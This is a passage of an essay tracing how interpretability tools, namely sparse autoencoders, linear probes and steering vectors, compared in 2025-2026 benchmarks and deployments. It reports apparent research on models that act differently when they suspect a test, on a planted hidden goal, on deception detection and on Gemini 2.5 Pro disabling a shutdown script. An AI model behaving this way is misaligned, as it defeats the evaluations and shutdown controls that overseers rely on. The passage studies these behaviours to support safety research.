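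Software and hardware may also have slowed progress. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues looked at 184 interpretability papers and found that 61 per cent of those since February 2023 studied models scoring below 40 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test where random guessing scores 25 per cent. They suspected that large models were too hard to run. TransformerLens made small models very convenient to study, and Nanda told beginners that these were enough for many important problems. That is true of circuits, but a company deciding whether to put a probe on its chatbot wants evidence from a model closer to the chatbot's size.

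The best evidence of delay concerns sparse autoencoders. Saphra and Wiegreffe list eleven works from 2024 that followed up Anthropic's results of October 2023. Nobody knows how many of the researchers involved would otherwise have worked on probes or steering, and some would surely have done neither. But difference-in-means steering was already available for comparison when the results came out, and the tests that showed how well sparse autoencoders did against it came only in 2025.

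## 2025–2026: How simple and circuit-derived tools compared in practical use

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025), the most direct of these tests, compared prompting, fine-tuning, difference in means, linear probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the same 500 concepts. Two members of the mainly Stanford-based group, Atticus Geiger and Christopher Potts, had swapped activations in BERT in 2020 to find out whether it follows an algorithm, so the test did not come from opponents of reverse-engineering.

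### Five hundred concepts

The concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, came from a list of automatically written labels for SAE features. Google DeepMind had trained these SAEs on Gemma 2, its family of open models. For each concept, a language model wrote 72 answers that incorporated it, and the Gemma model under test wrote 72 ordinary answers. The simple methods learned their directions from these 144 examples. The SAEs needed no examples because each concept was already the label of one of their features.

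The group tested detection on about 72 more texts per concept, including some that use a related word in a different sense. They measured AUROC, the probability that a method scores a random text with the concept higher than a random text without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

To test steering, they added each direction to the activations while Gemma followed ten ordinary instructions. Another language model rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it brought in the concept (c), followed the instruction (i) and read as fluent text (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

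score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

and it is zero if any of the ratings is zero. Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2, while a fluent answer about the bridge that ignores the question gets nothing. The group tried 14 strengths for each vector, chose the best on half of the instructions, and reported the score on the other half. The table shows averages over two sizes of Gemma and two layers in each.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
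|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with few parameters (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the group's own trained vector | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the 144 examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

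Difference in means did better than SAEs at both detection and steering, even though the concepts came from the SAEs' own list. The SAEs' low detection score was partly due to the labels. When the group ignored the labels and picked whichever feature best fitted the examples, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve. Counting words scored 0.914 on detection, so this half of the benchmark was fairly easy and is a weak test of how well methods detect subtle concepts.

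The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering, probably because a probe's weights can point well away from the difference in means. In the LEACE example, the weights lay along (1, 2) and the difference in means along (1, 0.5). Adding (1, 2) would push activations mainly along the second coordinate, which the concept changes less.

No steering vector came close to prompting. The prompting score rose from 0.71 on the smaller Gemma to 1.07 on the larger, while difference in means stayed at 0.24. Prompting is therefore the better way to get a model to talk about a topic such as bridges. Steering is more promising where a prompt would defeat the purpose, for example when signs of a test change how a model behaves.

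### Probes on unfamiliar data

Google DeepMind's interpretability team looked for an advantage of SAEs on new kinds of data. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that an ordinary probe can learn accidental patterns in its training data, and that a probe restricted to a few meaningful SAE features should learn fewer of them and so generalize better.

They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to recognise prompts in which the user wants something harmful, using 4,046 examples, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, some with disguises that did not occur in training. The linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on these new datasets. A probe using a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Probes using about 20 features could, and they did well on fresh prompts of the same kind but distinctly worse on the new datasets, which was the opposite of what the team had predicted.

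The SAE seemed to lose relevant information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations had an AUROC about 0.002 lower on familiar prompts but 0.04 to 0.05 lower on new ones. Training the SAE further on chats closed about half of the gap between SAE probes and linear probes.

The SAE helped the linear probe in one way. Early on, one of the SAE features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison, since the linear probe might otherwise have learned to detect punctuation.

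Two members of the team, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also worked on a broader study by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* It covered 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or basketball players' names. For each task, the researchers used validation data to choose the best of five ordinary methods, then chose again with SAE probes added to the options. They compared the two choices on test data.

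This design measures what SAE probes add for someone who already has the other methods. With plenty of training data, the researchers' rule chose an SAE probe in 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. SAE probes also gave no consistent benefit when the researchers reduced the training data to as few as two examples, made one of the two answers rare, or replaced some correct labels with wrong ones. On eight tasks with altered test data, for instance in another language, SAE probes often did worse than ordinary logistic regression.

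In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers wrote that they had wanted SAEs to win. Promising results repeatedly misled them at first, but the improvements disappeared once they found a strong enough baseline. An Anthropic team, for example, had reported a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting misuse of biology, because SAE features can be pooled over a whole text. Kantamneni and colleagues found that pooling did not systematically beat a probe that learns which tokens to attend to. They could also find faults in a dataset without an SAE, by reading the texts that a linear probe scored highest.

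These two studies share authors, so they are not fully independent. But Smith and colleagues also had support from Wu and colleagues' steering results and from Apollo Research, a safety organisation, which had found linear probes better than SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour. In March 2025 the DeepMind team lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research. They expected SAEs to stay useful for investigating mysterious failures, but thought the field had probably invested too much in them.

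### Finding what nobody had specified

All these tests started from a concept someone had already named, so they didn't measure how well the tools find unexpected concepts, where SAEs should be most useful. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the DeepMind team called SAEs a powerful tool for this kind of discovery, despite their disappointment with SAE probes.

Researchers found SAE features that indicate whether a model can recall facts about a person or thing, and steering with these features changed whether it refused to answer for lack of knowledge. The DeepMind team considered this more convincing than an ordinary steering result because the search for the features had not involved refusals. A steering vector made from examples of "I don't know" would be expected to affect refusals.

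SAEs also helped in an exercise at Anthropic, in which researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and colleagues who did not know the goal tried to find it. This is a weaker case for SAEs because the colleagues could search a dataset that included the documents used to plant the goal, and searching these by meaning was a good baseline. The DeepMind team doubted that the approach would transfer to a model whose goal nobody had planted.

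The clearest success for circuit tracing involves poetry. When Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, features for possible rhyme words become active at the end of the first line, before the model begins the second. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic saw this in an attribution graph, although they had set out to show that the model did not plan ahead. When they suppressed the planned word, the model wrote a line that ended in a different rhyme. Someone who already suspected planning could have trained a probe for the rhyme word at the same position, but the team found it in the graph without suspecting it.

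SAEs occasionally work better for detection too. Nguyen and colleagues found SAE probes better at recognising personal information, though not when the text was only in English. Anthropic has also kept using SAEs on its strongest models. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the company's methods, describes an SAE trained on Claude Mythos Preview, with features for concepts such as strategic manipulation, avoiding suspicion and guilt over wrongdoing. Researchers calculate which features influenced a particular action, which gives them a list of possible motives without having to guess them first. Anthropic also lists large-scale monitoring of activations during reinforcement learning among its methods.

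### Steering a model that suspected a test

In September 2025 Anthropic used both kinds of direction on a model it was about to release. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes 100 invented scenarios that gave a model a chance to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. Claude Sonnet 4 had taken misaligned actions in about 11 per cent of them. Sonnet 4.5 took none, but in over 80 per cent it wrote that the situation looked like a test, so its good behaviour might not carry over to real work.

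Anthropic's researchers tried to suppress this awareness by steering against it at every token position. They tested 14 vectors, ten of which were SAE features, such as one for fake or suspicious content. The other four each came from a single pair of prompts, like Turner's "Love" minus "Hate" vector. One pair contrasted a statement that the following scenario was fictional with a statement that it was real.

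All 14 vectors made the model mention testing less often. With some, the model also began to take misaligned actions, in at most 8 to 9 per cent of scenarios. With most, the rate was zero or 1 to 5 per cent. Steering against ten random SAE features of the same length produced no misaligned actions, so these actions were not simply due to damage from a large edit.

The effect of steering depended on the test. The steered Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved a few per cent of the time on 50 prompts about sabotaging research, compared with over 40 per cent for the unsteered Sonnet 4. It never misbehaved on a test about financial crime. Anthropic concluded that awareness of testing explained part of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour, but that the model had also improved in other ways.

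The DeepMind team made this their main example of practical interpretability and said Sonnet 4.5 had been "deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass". That goes beyond the evidence. As Anthropic pointed out, noticing a test might just remind the model of its principles. The vectors may also have encoded something about ethics as well as awareness of testing. Anthropic thought this unlikely, since none of the prompt pairs mentions good or bad behaviour, but could not rule it out.

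According to the DeepMind team, the best vector came from a single pair of prompts. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, likewise used the case to argue that simple steering was more effective than complex methods. However, the comparison was uneven, because Anthropic set all the SAE vectors to the same length but kept the natural lengths of the others, and tuned the strengths by trial and error. In a second experiment with 50 longer, automated audits, the SAE feature for suspicious content and the vector for fictional scenarios each increased several kinds of bad behaviour. It is fair to say that SAEs did not beat plain steering, but there is less evidence that plain steering was better.

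Anthropic's researchers also used the SAE before any steering, to compare versions of the model from different stages of training. They found that some features, including the one for suspicious content, had become more active on tests of misalignment. This suggested that the model had become better at recognising tests during training. The researchers could also have measured the change with a pair of prompts, but they would first have had to think of the right pair.

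### Probes on live traffic

AI companies have also used linear probes and closely related methods on ordinary users' conversations. A company can look for misuse by having a second language model read every conversation, but this may double its costs. A probe is cheaper because it reuses activations the main model has already computed.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how DeepMind developed probes for Google's chatbot to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. They found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. A standard linear probe averages its score over all n tokens:

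score = (1/n) Σ w·xⱼ

Suppose a probe flags any prompt whose average token score is above zero, and a prompt contains ten suspicious tokens that score 6 each, while every other token scores −1. If the prompt is 20 tokens long, the average is 2.5 and the probe flags it. The probe misses the same request in a 1,000-token prompt, because the average falls to −0.93.

Taking the highest score instead of the average solves this, but a single odd token can then cause a false alarm. The DeepMind team's preferred probe first passes the activations through a small neural network, so it is not strictly linear. It then computes a weighted average over every window of ten tokens and takes the highest result. In tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was about as accurate as a prompted Gemini model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The team reduced errors further by using the probe alone when its score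 was very high or very low and sending the remaining 8 per cent of cases to Gemini, although the error bars were wide. Google has since deployed such probes in Gemini, but they still do little to stop attackers who adapt to them.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, describes a system with a similar division of labour. A linear probe screens every exchange between a user and the model, and suspicious exchanges go to a second probe and a separately trained classifier, which are used together. Two-stage screening and other technical improvements had already cut the computation needed by Anthropic's earlier classifier by a factor of 5.4, and adding probes cut it by another factor of 8. On real traffic the system flagged 0.05 per cent of exchanges, compared with 0.38 per cent for an older version. The probes and the classifier detected different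 signs of harm, so combining them worked better than using either alone.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, lists real-time classifiers among the model's protections against chemical and biological misuse. According to NeuralTrust, a security company, Opus 5's safeguards against cyberattacks use two stages, with a probe that screens all traffic and passes suspicious conversations to a language model.

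Probes are less impressive at catching false statements that a model makes up. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that in models with more than 410 million parameters, the model's confidence in its own output predicted errors at least as well as a probe did. In all seven models tested, steering failed to correct the errors. A probe can still warn of an error before the model has written anything, which matters if a wrong answer could do harm as soon as somebody reads it.

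### How steering works, after the fact

For years, people steered language models with little idea of how adding a vector in the middle of a network changes its output. In April 2026, *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha) used circuit analysis to study vectors that make a chat model more or less likely to refuse a request. One vector was a difference in means, and two others were trained by different methods.

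The steering vectors pointed in quite different directions, with cosines between 0.10 and 0.42, but they acted through largely the same circuits, which overlapped by roughly 90 per cent or more. A circuit identified for one vector also accounted for most of another's effect. In three open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, about a tenth of the connections between components was enough to recover 85 per cent of the effect. The vectors mainly changed what attention heads passed on and had little effect on where they attended. Fixing attention at its unsteered pattern made steering only 8.83 per cent less effective.

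This helps to explain why so many recipes for steering vectors work. A vector can work without matching an exact "refusal direction", as long as it affects the right components. The finding covers one behaviour in fairly small models, so it may not hold for honesty or tone. Cheng and colleagues also found that they could discard 85 to 96 per cent of a vector's numbers and keep most of its effect. This saves little, since adding a vector takes almost no compute, but knowing which components matter could help someone work out why a vector has failed.

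The study applied reverse-engineering to explain a method that was already in use. It drew on both research communities. Its main technique, activation patching, goes back to Vig and colleagues, and Sarah Wiegreffe had co-written the history of the word "mechanistic" with Naomi Saphra.

### The argument over credit

In April 2025, a month after DeepMind's team lowered the priority of SAE research, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for the ambitious aim in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wanted something like a brain scan for models, which would probably reveal a wide range of problems, including a tendency to deceive. He argued that nobody can stop the progress of AI, but that people can influence the order in which they build things, and he wanted interpretability to mature before models become overwhelmingly powerful. Anthropic hoped to be able to detect most problems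 reliably by 2027. Probes alone cannot provide such an examination, because each one detects only what somebody has thought to look for.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott took the opposite view in May, in their article *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argued that the behaviour of a complex system emerges from too many small interactions for anyone to trace, and that a model that fills terabytes probably cannot be compressed into an explanation that fits in a person's head. They thought years of effort had produced little of use, and that researchers should work from the top down, starting with representations.

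Hendrycks was not a neutral judge, since he was the senior member of the team that wrote *Representation Engineering*. The benchmarks don't clearly favour that team's technique, linear artificial tomography, either. It steered worse than SAEs in tests by Wu and colleagues, though they paired its examples at random, which may have put it at a disadvantage. The simple method that did well was difference in means, which is older than either programme.

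In December 2025 the DeepMind team agreed that complete reverse-engineering was far out of reach. One reason was that networks often compensate when researchers disable a part, which makes experiments hard to interpret. Nanda's own view of the field had already changed by July, from a low chance of an incredibly big deal to what Wiblin summarised as a "high chance of medium big deal".

The team still claimed that interpretability had achieved real successes with a useful but highly incomplete understanding of models. Researchers had found planning, name recognition and a basic form of introspection inside models. They had also worked out what models learn in fine-tuning, helped explain causes of deception and blackmail, and made investigations systematic enough for AI agents to carry out.

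The examples on the list differ in what they owe to reverse-engineering. The planning result came from an attribution graph, so it is a success for circuit tracing. In another of the team's examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro had sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, without examining any activations, and found confusion about which of two instructions took priority. When they clarified the priority in the prompt, the model always complied.

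For cases like these, the team credited researchers' skills more than their methods. They said that steering Sonnet 4.5 was not mechanistic interpretability, but was a project best done by mechanistic interpretability researchers. The claim has some merit, because someone who has spent years intervening on activations will think of steering when a test stops working, and will know to try random vectors as a control. But people can also learn those skills without reverse-engineering networks. Turner's team learned to steer while testing a theory of motivation, and Giulianelli and colleagues did so while studying grammar.

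The same distinction applies to the deployed probes. Nanda was on the team that built them for Gemini, and Hoagy Cunningham, who led Anthropic's project, had earlier led one of the first papers on SAEs in language models. People from the reverse-engineering programme therefore deserve credit for refining probes and making them work in products, but not for inventing them. Kramár and colleagues themselves attribute linear probes to Alain and Bengio. By the same reasoning, the programme still deserves credit for its contribution to SAEs, even though SAE probes performed poorly.

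DeepMind's critics thought practical tests were the wrong measure of basic research. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* describes pure research as a slow bet that understanding networks will prove useful in ways nobody can specify in advance. On this view, judging it by a chosen task would reward whatever improves performance on that task. One reader asked people to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world, and considering only plans that would work within ten years.

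The DeepMind team conceded that the critics might be right, and disagreed among themselves about how much undirected research the field needs. But they thought there was already too much of it relative to its value, because researchers enjoy it. The critics' argument is also hard to test, because undirected research could still bring unexpected benefits after any number of disappointing results.

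The history of probes supports the critics, though it doesn't particularly support reverse-engineering. Neither Alain and Bengio nor Shi and colleagues were trying to build a chatbot filter that needed little compute, and their idea took about ten years to become one.
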